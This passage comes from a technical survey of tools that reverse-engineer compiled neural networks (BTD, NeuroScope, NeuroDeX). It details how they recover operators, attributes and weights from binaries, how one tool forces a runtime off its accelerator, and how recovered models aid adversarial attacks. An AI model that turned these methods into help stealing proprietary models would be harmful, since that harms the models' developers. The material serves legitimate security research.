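The same 2025 paper also qualifies DnD's claim to work with any compiler, describing it as relying on code patterns and data layouts typical of Glow and TVM, with rules written for those two compilers. Both descriptions can be true, because the formula for convolution is the same under every compiler, while the steps that locate the operator and work out its padding depend on how the compiler arranges its code.

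Li and colleagues argue that symbolic execution is slow and limits the size of the networks DnD can analyse, noting that Wu and colleagues tested only three small ones. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has measured the limit. Li and colleagues timed their own tool against BTD, not DnD, and Wu and colleagues published no running times. The number of weights may not be the main problem, since DnD goes through each loop once however many weights the loop covers. Long, heavily unrolled functions and networks with many operators are more likely to slow it down.

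DnD's rule for splitting fused operators covers a convolution joined to an activation, but not the multiplications and additions that TVM can also fuse into a convolution. Li and colleagues say that DnD doesn't handle compiler optimisations effectively, and Liu and colleagues, whose BTD analyses the program as it runs, say that DnD doesn't explore the effects of those optimisations in depth. The Glow results show that the first criticism is too broad, since Li and colleagues themselves report that Glow applies full optimisation by default and that almost all its fusions join a convolution to an activation. DnD recovered all six TVM binaries correctly, but Wu and colleagues don't report which optimisation level they used.

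Neither the tests nor the microcontroller experiment covered quantised models, which are common on the small devices DnD targets. This is a serious gap, and DnD has no published method for finding the models' scaling factors.

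## BTD: recovering a network by watching it run

Liu and colleagues presented BTD (short for "Bin to DNN") at USENIX Security 2023. It takes a stripped program for 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, and recovers the network's operators, connections, attributes and weights, so that an analyst can rebuild the network in PyTorch. BTD runs the program and records which memory each operator reads and writes, whereas DnD never runs the firmware it analyses.

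Running the program limits which targets BTD can analyze. The analyst needs a machine that can run the program, an input in the right format and a tool that can record individual instructions. BTD uses Intel Pin, which works only on x86 processors, whereas DnD also handles Arm code. But BTD works with real memory addresses, so it doesn't have to derive them from symbols.

The method has five steps:

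1. Label each function with the operator or operators it performs.
2. Run the program and link operators whose output address is another operator's input address.
3. Record the instructions of each operator and discard those that don't affect its output.
4. Turn the remaining instructions into a formula and work out the attributes from the addresses in it.
5. Copy the weights out of memory.

### Why one meaningless input is enough

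Running a program normally executes only part of its code. A word processor's spelling checker, for example, doesn't run until someone checks a spelling, so analysts who study software by running it usually need many inputs.

In a compiled network, every operator runs for every input, and each loop repeats a fixed number of times. If an analyst gives the three-layer classifier a photograph of a cat and then a plain grey square, the first convolution performs 442,368 multiplications both times, in the same order and on the same addresses. Only the values at those addresses change. *BTD*, a set of slides by Liu, Yuan and colleagues for the Black Hat security conference, describes such a program as having only one execution path.

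BTD can therefore use any image of the right size, even random noise. This is an advantage over copying a network by querying it, which requires a large set of realistic inputs, such as medical images for a medical classifier.

A single run can miss parts of a network. If the network contains an if-statement, one run covers only one branch. A short sentence uses only the rows for its own words in an embedding, the table that turns words into lists of numbers. BTD finds the number of rows by dividing the size of the whole table by the length of a row, and one short sentence wouldn't reveal the table's full size.

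### Labelling the functions

BTD's classifier, like NNReverse's, learns from functions with known labels. It uses only each instruction's opcode, which names the operation, and ignores registers and addresses. It also splits opcodes into common pieces, so `mulps` and `vmulps`, two forms of floating-point multiplication, share the piece `mulps`.

A small recurrent network then processes the pieces in order and gives a yes or no for each of the possible operators (30 for TVM, 14 for Glow). A convolution fused with a ReLU should get two yeses, and a function that only manages memory should get none.

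For training data, Liu and colleagues compiled 15 image classifiers from the ONNX Zoo, a public collection of networks, and took the labels from the compilers' records. They left out the networks they planned to test. Training took less than an hour, and labelling a program takes about a second.

An extended version of the classifier identifies the compiler and whether its optimisations were on. BTD needs this information because compilers pass tensors to functions in different orders. TVM's convolutions receive the input first and the output last, while Glow's receive the output first.

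BTD also checks the labels against information it recovers later. If a function labelled "convolution and ReLU" has no maximum in its formula, BTD removes "ReLU" from the label. If an addition takes one of its inputs from stored constants instead of another operator, BTD relabels it as adding biases. When the classifier's confidence is below 80% and no rule detects an error, BTD flags the label for human help.

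### Linking operators by memory address

Each operator function receives the addresses of its tensors when the program calls it. Pin records these addresses at every call. Suppose a small network with a shortcut produces this invented record:

| Call | Operator | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution | 0x1000 | 0x2000 |
| 2 | Convolution | 0x2000 | 0x3000 |
| 3 | Addition | 0x2000 and 0x3000 | 0x4000 |

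The addition uses the outputs of both convolutions, so the shortcut runs from call 1 to call 3. When tensors share a memory slot, the analyst links each input to the most recent call that wrote to its address.

Watching the network run solves two problems that limited LibSteal. BTD can tell apart layers with identical shapes, because their tensors have separate addresses while the network needs both. It can also identify each repeated layer, even when the layers share one function, because each use is a separate call. BTD's output file lists each operator's function and occurrence number (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *USENIX'23 Artifact Appendix*).

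Recovering the topology takes a few seconds. For programs compiled by TVM without optimisation, the recovered graphs matched the originals completely. Optimised programs are harder to compare because fusion changes the graph, so for those Liu and colleagues checked whether the rebuilt networks behaved like the originals.

### Trimming the trace

BTD has to examine the arithmetic of convolutions and fully connected layers to recover their attributes. Pin can record every instruction that a function runs, but recording one convolution can take several hours and fill hundreds of gigabytes. BTD therefore records only one pass through the outermost loop, which is enough if that pass includes the full calculation of at least one output number.

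This shorter record can still take up several gigabytes. Much of it is bookkeeping, such as counting loops and moving pointers. BTD removes this with taint analysis, a method that tracks which data depend on which. It marks the output and works backwards, keeping only the instructions that contributed to it. Here is an invented fragment:

```
1  movss xmm1, [rcx]    load an input from 0x29b8
2  mulss xmm1, [rdx]    multiply it by the weight at 0x4470
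3  addss xmm0, xmm1     add the product to the total
4  add   rcx, 4         move to the next input
5  movss [rdi], xmm0    store the total as the output
```

Line 5 stores the output from register xmm0. Line 4 changes only a pointer, so it can be removed. Line 3 adds xmm1 to xmm0, so it stays, and so do lines 1 and 2, which produce the value in xmm1. The pointer arithmetic isn't needed because the record already contains the address of every load.

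Liu and colleagues give the average number of instructions before and after this step:

| Operator | Recorded | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, Glow | 12,494,354 | 104,377 | 0.8% |
| Convolution, TVM without optimisation | 368,697 | 41,571 | 11.3% |
| Convolution, TVM with full optimisation | 403,949 | 63,527 | 15.7% |
| Fully connected, TVM with full optimisation | 2,391,832 | 170,336 | 7.1% |

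BTD then uses symbolic execution to combine the remaining instructions into a formula, which contains actual addresses where DnD's has loop variables. Liu and colleagues wrote their own symbolic execution engine because existing tools didn't support the floating-point instructions common in these programs.

### Attributes from memory offsets

The paper's example is a convolution with a 2×2 filter and a 3×3 input, the same sizes as in DnD's example. Its formula for one output is:

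```
output = load(0x29b8) * load(0x4470)
       + load(0x29bc) * load(0x4474)
       + load(0x29c4) * load(0x4478)
       + load(0x29c8) * load(0x447c)
```

The function's arguments show that the addresses on the left belong to the input and those on the right to the weights. Measured from the first input address, the inputs are at 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the offsets reveal several attributes:

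- **Kernel size:** 0 and 4 are neighbours, and so are 12 and 16. Each run contains two numbers, so the kernel is 2×2.
- **Input channels:** The formula uses four inputs and the kernel covers four positions, so there is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 channel.
- **Input width:** The second row starts 12 bytes after the first, so a row has 12 / 4 = 3 numbers.

Padding comes from comparing this width with the previous operator's output. If that output were only 1×1, the compiler must have added a border, and the padding would be (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on each side. (The paper prints the calculation as (3 − 2) / 2, which would give one half.)

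The same method works for the 7×7 convolution used to illustrate TVM's three files. Each output is a sum of 147 products, and the input addresses come in runs of seven, so the kernel is 7×7 and there are 147 / 49 = 3 input channels. If the function copies the image into a buffer with a border, the rows start 920 bytes apart, so the buffer is 230 numbers wide. The image is 224 wide, so the padding is (230 − 224) / 2 = 3.

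One formula describes only one output number, so it can't show how many filters there are. BTD runs the program again, this time recording only memory addresses, to measure the whole block of weights. It then divides:

output channels = number of weights / (input channels × kernel height × kernel width)

The example's weights take up 37,632 bytes, or 9,408 numbers at 4 bytes each. Each filter has 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 weights, so there are 9,408 / 147 = 64 output channels.

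The size of the output gives the stride. The convolution writes 3,211,264 bytes, or 802,816 numbers. Divided among 64 channels, that is 12,544 numbers per map, and the square root gives a height of 112. BTD then solves this equation for the stride S:

112 = floor((224 + 2 × 3 − 7) / S) + 1

Only S = 2 works. Taking the square root is valid only if the maps are square, which is true of most image classifiers but not of every network.

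The equation also assumes equal padding on both sides. A layer with TensorFlow's uneven padding, 2 on one side and 3 on the other, would have a buffer 229 numbers wide, and the equation would give a padding of 2.5. BTD rejects convolution dimensions that aren't whole numbers, so an analyst would at least get a warning.

Dilation is a bigger omission, because none of the published rules cover it. If the small 2×2 filter had a dilation of 2, its input offsets would be 0, 8, 24 and 32. No two offsets are adjacent, so BTD's rule would give a 1×1 kernel with four input channels. A person reading the formula could spot the mistake from the regular spacing of the offsets.

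The formula also reveals a pooling operator's window size, because a 3×3 max pooling takes the largest of nine inputs and a 2×2 one takes the largest of four. BTD finds the stride by comparing the formulas of two neighbouring outputs. If their lowest input addresses are 8 bytes apart, the stride is 2.

BTD can find the dimensions of a fully connected layer only by counting its multiplications and the bytes it writes. The last layer of the three-layer classifier performs 8,192 multiplications for each output and writes 40 bytes, so it has 8,192 inputs and 10 four-byte outputs.

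### Reading the weights

Once BTD knows where the weights start and how many there are, it copies them from memory while the program runs. It must then work out their order, since both TVM and Glow may store them in blocks.

BTD works out the block sizes from the weight addresses in the formula. In one of the paper's examples, a convolution has 256 filters, 128 input channels and a 3×3 kernel. Counted in numbers from the first weight, one output uses the weights at these positions:

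0, 1024, 2048, 32, 1056, 2080, 64, 1088, 2112, ...

The first three weights are neighbours in a row of the kernel and are stored 1,024 places apart. The fourth belongs to the next input channel and is only 32 places from the first. The compiler therefore grouped the weights into blocks of 32 input channels by 32 output channels, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. The stored array has the shape 8×4×3×3×32×32, and BTD can restore the weights to their ordinary order.

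This method also works for Glow's programs, which lack TVM's shape checks.

Whether BTD can recover batch normalisation depends on the compiler settings. With TVM's optimisations off, each batch normalisation becomes a chain of 11 simple operations with its constants still separate, and BTD can recover each one. With optimisations on, the compiler folds the constants into the convolution. BTD recovers 11,703,912 parameters for ResNet18 from the unoptimised program and 11,684,712 from the optimised one, and folding probably accounts for the difference. For VGG16, which has no batch normalisation, it recovers 138,357,544 from both.

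### Results on 65 programs

Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 programs from eight versions of three compilers. They compiled six image classifiers and FastText, a small text classifier, with three versions each of TVM and Glow. They compiled each network with TVM both with and without optimisation, which made 63 programs in total. The other two programs were VGG11 compiled with two versions of NNFusion.

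The researchers rebuilt each recovered network and, for TVM and Glow, compiled it again with the same compiler and settings. They then compared the labels and confidence scores from the original and rebuilt versions on 100 ImageNet photographs, or 50 made-up inputs for FastText. DnD's test used many more images but compared only labels, so BTD's test is stricter for each image.

BTD recovered 59 of the 65 networks correctly. Experienced users could quickly fix three of the other six.

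All six failures involve ResNet18 compiled with TVM, three with optimisation and three without. BTD's results did not change between versions of the same compiler, so the three failures in each group are one failure repeated. The successes repeat in the same way, so the 65 programs amount to about 22 different tests, of which BTD passed 20.

| ResNet18 compiled with | Attributes recovered | Weights recovered | Rebuilt network matches |
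|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 65 of 65 | 100% | yes |
| TVM without optimisation | 47 of 51 (92.15%) | 99.37% | after automatic correction |
| TVM with full optimisation | 78 of 78 | 99.37% | only after a manual repair |

NNFusion's programs were easier for BTD because they call functions from a mathematical library. The called function reveals the operator type, and the calls pass the attributes as ordinary numbers. BTD also recovered two small recurrent networks, which process sequences, from Glow programs. There were no usable TVM programs for these two networks because the TVM versions either crashed or produced programs with the wrong output.

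The whole evaluation took 60 hours, according to the paper. But according to the artifact appendix, written for reviewers who wanted to reproduce the work, recording and trimming all the traces takes more than a week and nearly a terabyte of disk space. Liu and colleagues gave the reviewers the trimmed traces in advance, so the reviewers' 24-hour test didn't need to repeat the slowest step.

The appendix also reports success on all 63 TVM and Glow programs, although the paper reports six failures. The appendix uses a weaker test, which runs each network on one example image and requires only the same label and similar scores. The released code may also include a fix that the paper's version lacked.

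### The two failures in ResNet18

In the unoptimised program, TVM had inserted a reshape before one convolution to speed it up. The convolution function therefore read a rearranged copy of its input, and the gaps between the addresses it read no longer matched the shape of the kernel. As a result, BTD calculated that the layer had 8.44 filters, 16 input channels and a 6×6 kernel.

A layer can't have 8.44 filters, so BTD's whole-number rule caught the error. BTD then worked out from the neighbouring operators that the layer received 64 maps and produced 128. The formula contained 576 multiplications, so the kernel size was √(576 / 64) = 3. The wrong answer gave the same count, since 16 × 6 × 6 is also 576. After this correction the rebuilt network matched the original.

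The optimised program caused a more serious error. TVM had stored the weights of 34 convolutions in blocks, and BTD worked out the order for 33 of them. The last one loaded its weights in an order that BTD's rules didn't cover, so BTD missed about 73,000 weights. Liu and colleagues think TVM's automatic search for faster loops probably produced that order.

Both failures probably involve the same layer. The layer in the first case has 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 73,728 weights, or 0.63% of the network, which matches the share missing from both programs.

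No rule caught the second error because every attribute was correct. The weights had the right number and shape but were in the wrong places. Liu and colleagues repaired the layer using the original network, which a real analyst wouldn't have, and then confirmed that everything else was right. An analyst without the original could run the rebuilt network alongside the program and look for the first operator whose outputs differed. That would identify the layer, but the analyst would still need to work out the correct order from the formula.

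### Attacks on a recovered network

To measure what an attacker gains by recovering the network, Liu and colleagues generated adversarial examples for ResNet18 with a white-box attack on the recovered network, in up to 40 small steps per image, and with a black-box attack on the compiled program. In 20 minutes, the white-box attack produced 34,780 examples and the black-box attack 228, which the paper reports as 151.4 times more.

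The comparison measures speed, and some of the gap may come from hardware. The recovered network could run on a graphics card, while the black-box method had to query a program compiled for an ordinary processor. The limit on changes was also generous, since a change of 0.3 on what appears to be a 0-to-1 scale could be large enough for a person to notice.

The attack targeted the fully optimised TVM program whose weights BTD couldn't fully recover. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they repaired the misplaced weights before the attack. They probably did, because a network with misplaced weights in one layer would be a poor substitute for the original.

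The BTD researchers also used the recovered network to create images with DeepInversion, a method that starts from noise and adjusts it until the network responds strongly to a chosen class. The results were recognisable pictures, whereas the same method applied to the compiled program produced only noise. Earlier research had shown that such images can be used to train a new network, so an attacker could use them in place of the developer's private data. The images are not copies of the training photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that BTD exposes individual training records.

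### The dispute over the test data

Li and colleagues, who built the competing decompiler NeuroDeX, found that about 57.9% of BTD's training data for TVM also appeared in its test data, compared with 18.3% for Glow. Liu and colleagues kept the test networks out of the training set, but overlap can still occur because different networks often contain the same layers. BTD also ignores registers and addresses, so its classifier cannot distinguish functions that differ only in those details.

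Li and colleagues removed the overlapping functions from the training data, retrained the classifier with its default settings and tested it on the six image networks. The stricter of their two accuracy measures counts a function as correct only if all its yes-or-no answers are right, while the other counts each answer separately.

| Compiler | Whole function correct | Each yes or no counted separately |
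|---|---|---|
| TVM 0.7, no optimisation | 80.40% | 96.42% |
| TVM 0.8, no optimisation | 64.43% | 94.57% |
| TVM 0.9 (development version), no optimisation | 61.31% | 98.50% |
| TVM 0.7, full optimisation | 70.33% | 98.04% |
| TVM 0.8, full optimisation | 57.67% | 97.05% |
| TVM 0.9 (development version), full optimisation | 54.86% | 97.10% |
| Glow 2020 | 72.57% | 97.33% |
| Glow 2021 | 79.36% | 98.48% |
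| Glow 2022 | 78.99% | 96.91% |

The averages hide large differences. With full optimisation in TVM 0.9, the classifier labelled 79.22% of Inception's functions correctly but only 2.94% of MobileNet's.

The measure in the right-hand column is too lenient. TVM has 30 possible operators, so a classifier that marked every operator as absent would score 29 out of 30, or 96.7%, on any function with a single operator, without identifying that operator.

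Liu and colleagues reported accuracies between 98.15% and 100%. Their paper defines a correct prediction as one that describes exactly the same operation, but the figures look more like the forgiving measure. VGG16 compiled without optimisation has an average of 215 functions, so one wrong function would reduce the score to about 99.5%, yet the paper gives 99.95% for one version. The difference between the two studies therefore probably comes from how they counted as well as from the overlap.

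Li and colleagues' test may also be too harsh because removing every function that appears in the test set takes away common ones, such as a plain ReLU, that a real analyst's training data would contain. An analyst who knew the compiler version could compile thousands of extra examples. But the analyst may not know the version, and Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one version often performs poorly on another. BTD's real accuracy on an unfamiliar network is probably between the two sets of results.

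The criticism applies to operator types, and so to the claim that BTD works without human help. BTD's correction rules cover a few specific mistakes, such as an extra ReLU, and probably couldn't repair a program in which a third of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels also affect later steps, because BTD uses the operator type to decide which of a function's arguments holds the weights.

The topology results don't depend on the classifier, since BTD links operators by their addresses. The methods for recovering attributes and weights also worked once the operators were labeled correctly. When Li and colleagues corrected the wrong labels by hand, BTD recovered every attribute of the six networks, and the rebuilt networks' outputs matched those of the original programs.

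## NeuroScope and NeuroDeX: interpreted, accelerated and quantised models

NNReverse, LibSteal, DnD and BTD all need machine code that a compiler generated for one particular network and that runs on an ordinary processor. But many devices use an interpreter that reads the network from a data file, do most of the arithmetic on a separate chip, or store the weights as small integers. Two systems from 2025 cover these cases. NeuroScope, by Wu and colleagues, identifies each operator from its input and output data. NeuroDeX, by Li and colleagues, has a large language model read the decompiled code of each function and gets the remaining information by running the program.

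### Identifying an operator from its data

In an interpreter-based program, the details of the network are in the data file, not in the code. Some vendors keep the file's format secret, as with DeepViewRT, a closed-source development kit for NXP's chips. To decode such a file from the program alone, an analyst would have to work out what every field means and how it leads to each function call.

NeuroScope doesn't read the file at all. Whatever the format, the interpreter has to turn the file into a series of calls, and each call reads one set of numbers from memory and writes another. A secret format is therefore weak protection against someone who can watch the program run. The numbers also follow the same mathematics on every device. This invented example shows what four operators do to the input 2, −1, 0, 3:

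| Operator | Output | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 0, 0, 3 | negative numbers become zero |
| Softmax | 0.256, 0.013, 0.035, 0.696 | all positive, adding up to 1 |
| Max pooling over pairs | 2, 3 | half as many numbers, each a copy of an input |
| Average pooling over pairs | 0.5, 1.5 | half as many numbers, each between two inputs |

Convolutions are harder because their output depends on weights the analyst doesn't know yet. The memory also holds only a row of numbers, without their shape, so eight numbers could be a 2×2×2 tensor or a 4×2 one. Trying every combination of shape, settings and weights would take far too long, so Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks to infer the operator instead.

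### Training on made-up operators

A generator produced the training data without using any compiled programs. For each example, it picked an operator type, chose random inputs, settings and weights, and calculated the output. It made 100,000 input and output pairs for each of 12 operator types, 1.2 million in total. The settings stayed within ranges common in real networks, such as kernels 1 to 7 wide, strides of 1 or 2, and filter counts that are powers of two up to 256. Because the generator needs no compiler, the same trained networks can work on any vendor's software.

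NeuroScope uses one network to classify the operator type and a separate network for each attribute, such as the kernel size or the stride. Each attribute network predicts a number, which NeuroScope then rounds. A single classifier for the type and all the attributes would be hard to train because, with five attributes and ten possible values for each, convolutions alone would need 100,000 categories.

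Each network contains two LSTMs, which read numbers one at a time and keep a running summary. The first LSTM reads the operator's input, and the second starts from that summary and reads the output. Wu and colleagues ruled out attention, the mechanism in most language models, because it compares every number with every other, and an input to a convolution can have more than 3.2 million numbers (64 × 224 × 224).

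The LSTMs alone identified 88.71% of the operators in held-out synthetic data. Adding ten simple statistics raised this to 98.13%. These statistics include the number of zeros, the mean, the minimum and the maximum of the input and output, and the ratio of their lengths. The number of zeros helps distinguish a plain convolution from one fused with a ReLU.

Pooling remained the weak point, at about 91%, because the classifier often confused max pooling with average pooling. Checking whether every output exactly equals one of its inputs could probably have prevented many of these errors, since this is always true of max pooling but rarely of average pooling.

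### Collecting the data from a device

NeuroScope first finds the operators in the running program. It looks for functions with deeply nested loops and vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and checks which of them run. For each one that runs, it records the memory addresses that the loops read and write, and groups neighbouring addresses into clusters. The largest cluster of written addresses is the output, and the largest cluster of read addresses is the input. If two read clusters are the same size, NeuroScope treats them as two inputs, as in an addition.

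The rule for inputs looks doubtful for fully connected layers. The last layer of the three-layer classifier reads 8,192 inputs but 81,920 weights, so the largest cluster would be the weights. Wu and colleagues don't explain how NeuroScope avoids this mistake, although it recognised at least 96% of the fully connected layers in their tests on real devices.

The procedure uses ten different inputs and takes a majority vote on each operator's type and attributes. NeuroScope finds the topology by matching the output addresses of one call to the input addresses of a later call, much as BTD does.

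The result is an ONNX file with the architecture but no weights. Wu and colleagues leave weight recovery to future work, but suggest that an analyst could find the memory that holds the weights with the same clustering, try each plausible order, and keep the one that reproduces the recorded output. This check could also catch errors like the misplaced weights in BTD's optimised ResNet18.

### Why an accelerator hides its inner steps

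Many phones and small devices have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip or part of a chip built for neural network arithmetic. Before running a network, the runtime divides its graph into parts and sends each part to hardware that supports its operators. The NPU receives a whole part at once. If that part contains a convolution, a ReLU, a second convolution and a second ReLU, an observer on the main processor can record the first operator's input and the last operator's output. The three tensors in between never appear in the program's ordinary memory accesses, and many different sequences of operators could produce that output from that input.

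*Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reports that the engine has no public instruction set or driver interface, and that an application has no documented way to confirm that a computation ran on it. The guide's chapter *Program and container format* reports that Apple's compiler can reduce a fused graph of any depth to one operation between two format conversions. The file that describes the calls was the same size for a one-operator graph as for a six-operator graph.

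NeuroScope avoids having to analyse the accelerator (NPU). An NPU typically supports only some operators, so the runtime usually includes ordinary processor code for all of them and uses it when the NPU is unavailable. Wu and colleagues made the NPU appear to be missing, and the runtime then ran the whole network on the main processor, one observable operator at a time. This worked with every development kit they tested.

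NeuroScope can't analyse runtimes that have no such fallback, including NVIDIA's TensorRT on its Jetson boards. Wu and colleagues propose recording the traffic between the processor and the accelerator. If the accelerator receives several operators at once, the recording would probably still show only the input and output of each group.

An accelerator's program can also be studied as a file. Apple's compiled container holds the weights and the settings for the engine's registers, including fields for the input size and the number of channels. Bryngelson's guide decodes a small test layer whose weights form a 64×64 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The 8,192 bytes of weights contain exactly 64 ones, spread over 16 blocks.

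This took much more work than reading a TVM parameter blob. According to the chapter *Methodology*, the author combined decompiled system software, measurements and, for the lowest level, a development machine with reduced boot security. The register layout also changes between chip generations, so a decoder for one may fail on the next.

### Five networks on three devices

Wu and colleagues report recovering five networks on three devices. They could measure accuracy for only four of them, on two devices, because the fifth came with a closed-source product and they had no original to compare it with.

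One of the two measured devices, an NXP board, has no accelerator or operating system and runs TensorFlow Lite Micro. The other, from Texas Instruments (TI), runs Linux and has an NPU. LeNet-5 and LSTM-MNIST classify handwritten digits, ResNet-18 classifies photographs, and Char-RNN classifies names letter by letter.

| Device | Network | Operator types correct in single runs | Whole architecture correct after voting |
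|---|---|---|---|
| NXP i.MX RT1050 | LeNet-5 | 98.6% | 100% |
| NXP i.MX RT1050 | ResNet-18 | 98.6% | 92% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | LeNet-5 | 97.4% | 100% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | ResNet-18 | 99.0% | 99% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | Char-RNN | 98.85% | 100% |
| TI SK-TDA4VM | LSTM-MNIST | 96.26% | 100% |

Each figure in the last column comes from 100 attempts, each using ten recorded runs. The topology was right every time, and all the errors were confusions between max and average pooling. The 92% is lower than the single-run accuracy would suggest. On that board, the classifier recognised ResNet-18's average pooling in 85.9% of single runs, so ten independent votes would give the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. But 8 of the 100 attempts failed, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

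NeuroScope also supports only 12 operator types, and the only fused one is a convolution with a ReLU. Wu and colleagues used the vendors' default compiler settings and didn't test heavier optimisation. Their code is public, but Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left NeuroScope out of their tests in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* because the released files didn't give enough guidance on using and configuring it. They also objected that its targets depend on Glow, which is no longer maintained. This objection is less convincing, since the two measured devices used TensorFlow Lite Micro and TI's own kit.

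### The closed-source case

The third device, NXP's i.MX 8M Plus, has an NPU and came with an image classifier for the DeepViewRT runtime. The classifier's labels matched those of ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and it classified 74.4% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures correctly.

NeuroScope recovered 58 operators, which Wu and colleagues describe as pairs of convolutions and ReLUs followed by an average pooling and a softmax. They identify the network as MobileNet v2, but the description doesn't fit it well, because MobileNet v2 has ten shortcut additions and the version that DnD recovered had 105 operators. The original MobileNet seems a closer match because it has no shortcuts, and its 27 pairs of convolutions and ReLUs, a pooling, a final layer and a softmax make 57 operators. NeuroScope's list of convolution attributes also lacks the number of groups, although both MobileNets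 rely on convolutions that process each channel separately.

The researchers then tested whether the recovered architecture helped an attacker. For the grey-box attack, in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, they adjusted a public, pretrained MobileNet v2 to imitate the product's outputs on the 1,000 pictures. They used this substitute to calculate small image changes that would cause errors. For the black-box comparison, they did the same with ResNet-50, as an attacker might without knowing the architecture.

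| Accuracy after the attack, by largest change allowed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, using ResNet-50 | 63.8% | 49.9% | 35.6% |
| Grey-box, using MobileNet v2 | 61.2% | 37.6% | 23.0% |

The architecture made little difference for the smallest changes and more for the larger ones, which people are more likely to notice. The comparison covers only one other substitute. An attacker could have guessed that a small device was running some kind of MobileNet and might have done just as well without NeuroScope. The advantage also depended on a public network with trained weights, which wouldn't exist for a truly private design.

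### A language model that reads decompiled functions

NeuroDeX works on ahead-of-time compiled programs, as DnD and BTD do, but it covers both Intel and 64-bit Arm processors and handles quantised models. Li and colleagues first tried to tell operators apart by the share of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions in each function, but the types overlapped too much. They concluded that a classifier must consider how the code uses the arithmetic, and chose the language model GPT-4o for this.

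Ghidra, a free decompiler, turns each function into C-like code. In TVM's programs, the shape checks at the start of each function are enough to identify some operator types. For example, a function that takes a 1×1000×1×1 tensor and returns a 1×1000 one is a flatten. For other types, the shapes narrow the options to a short list, and the language model reads the code and chooses one. The prompt is a couple of sentences long and includes no examples from a particular compiler version. BTD, by contrast, needs a separately trained classifier for each version.

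NeuroDeX takes extra steps to analyse TVM's fused functions. It runs the program with any input of the right format and records the address of every argument. If an extra argument to a convolution is an earlier operator's output, the function includes a shortcut addition. Otherwise, NeuroDeX finds the first instruction that reads the argument and follows the value until the code multiplies or adds it. The language model then checks the end of the function for an activation, such as a ReLU.

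Glow's programs have no shape checks, so the language model has to choose from the full list of operators. NeuroDeX works out a convolution's shape from the memory the convolution reads. The number of biases gives the number of output channels. NeuroDeX then uses this, the number of weights and the kernel size to calculate the number of input channels, much as BTD does.

NeuroDeX finds the stride and padding by starting with a stride of 1 and no padding, then trying larger values until the input and output sizes fit. This usually gives a sensible answer, but like BTD's rules it ignores dilation, so it would identify a 3×3 convolution with dilation 2 and padding 2 as an undilated one with padding 1.

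The method for max pooling is more reliable. NeuroDeX records one input and output, then tries different windows, strides and paddings until its own calculation gives exactly the same output. For average pooling, the language model looks for the constant that divides the sum. Multiplication by 0.020408, or 1/49, means a 7×7 window. Ordinary code could find the window size with a division and a square root, but the language model sometimes got it wrong. For the constant 0.00591716, or 1/169, it answered 17 instead of 13.

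### Results on 88 unquantised programs

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 stripped executables from 12 networks, including 88 without quantisation. Of these, 54 repeated the networks and compiler settings from BTD's tests. The others used TVM 0.17, a newer version, on Intel and Arm processors.

NeuroDeX identified 99.22% of the operators in the TVM programs and 97.62% in the Glow programs. Its lowest score on a single program was 86.36% (19 of 22 functions), for VGG16 compiled with the 2020 version of Glow. BTD's retrained classifier scored 68.18% on the same program.

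After corrections, all the rebuilt networks gave the same labels as the originals and almost identical scores on up to 500 inputs each. For Inception v1, the original used in this comparison was the ONNX network from which Glow had compiled the program. The rebuilt network agreed with it completely, but gave the same label as Glow's program on only 96.4% of the inputs. Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a loss of precision during compilation, so the recovered network was closer to the developer's original than the program was.

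NeuroDeX could correct only some of the errors in operator type automatically. In 36.2% of them, the compiler had split one operator into several functions, which NeuroDeX could repair by matching known patterns. Another 13.8% were wrong activations, which it could find by comparing values inside the rebuilt network with those in the running program. The remaining 50% were miscellaneous mistakes that stopped the rebuilt network from running, and a person had to check the decompiled code. An unattended run would therefore often have produced an incomplete result, but the errors were few and easy to locate.

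NeuroDeX was also faster than BTD. On four networks, BTD took on average 6.79 times as long as NeuroDeX for TVM programs without optimisation, 2.77 times as long for TVM programs with full optimisation and 12.76 times as long for Glow. These times cover only the recognition of types and attributes, not the manual repairs.

Li and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that the choice of language model matters little, but only for the stronger models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 scored at least 93% in every test, while GPT-4o mini identified 31% to 37% of the operators in Glow programs. Glow is harder because the model receives no shapes and no shortlist of candidates. All the models they tested date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

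Neither system has been shown to recover transformers, the type of network behind most language models. NeuroScope doesn't support their main building block. Li and colleagues left transformers out partly because they knew of no mature way to compile language models into stand-alone programs, but Hu and colleagues have since used TVM to compile two small ones, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

### Why quantised weights are harder to restore

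A quantised program does its arithmetic on integers, so a layer's inputs and outputs have scales as well as its weights. If s_w, s_x and s_y are the scales of the weights, inputs and outputs, the ordinary formula y = Σ w · x becomes:

q_y = M · Σ q_w · q_x, where M = s_w · s_x / s_y

The q values are the stored integers, and this version leaves out biases and zero points. Without the factor M, the sums would soon become too large for the small integers in the next layer. M is usually a small fraction, so the compiler expresses it as a multiplication by a large integer followed by a bit shift. In Li and colleagues' example, the code multiplies by 1,868,940,544 and shifts the result by 40 bits, which divides it by 2⁴⁰, so M is about 0.0017.

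An analyst can copy the integers q_w from memory and read M in the code, but recovering the original weights, s_w · q_w, also requires s_w, which M alone doesn't determine. Weight, input and output scales of 0.01, 0.034 and 0.2 give M = 0.0017, but so do scales of 0.02, 0.017 and 0.2, which would make every weight twice as large. Compiler optimisation can also make M harder to find, because the multiplication by M can look like any other in the function.

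Rounding also loses some information that can't be recovered from the program. With a scale of 0.01, the weights 0.1274 and 0.1312 both become 13.

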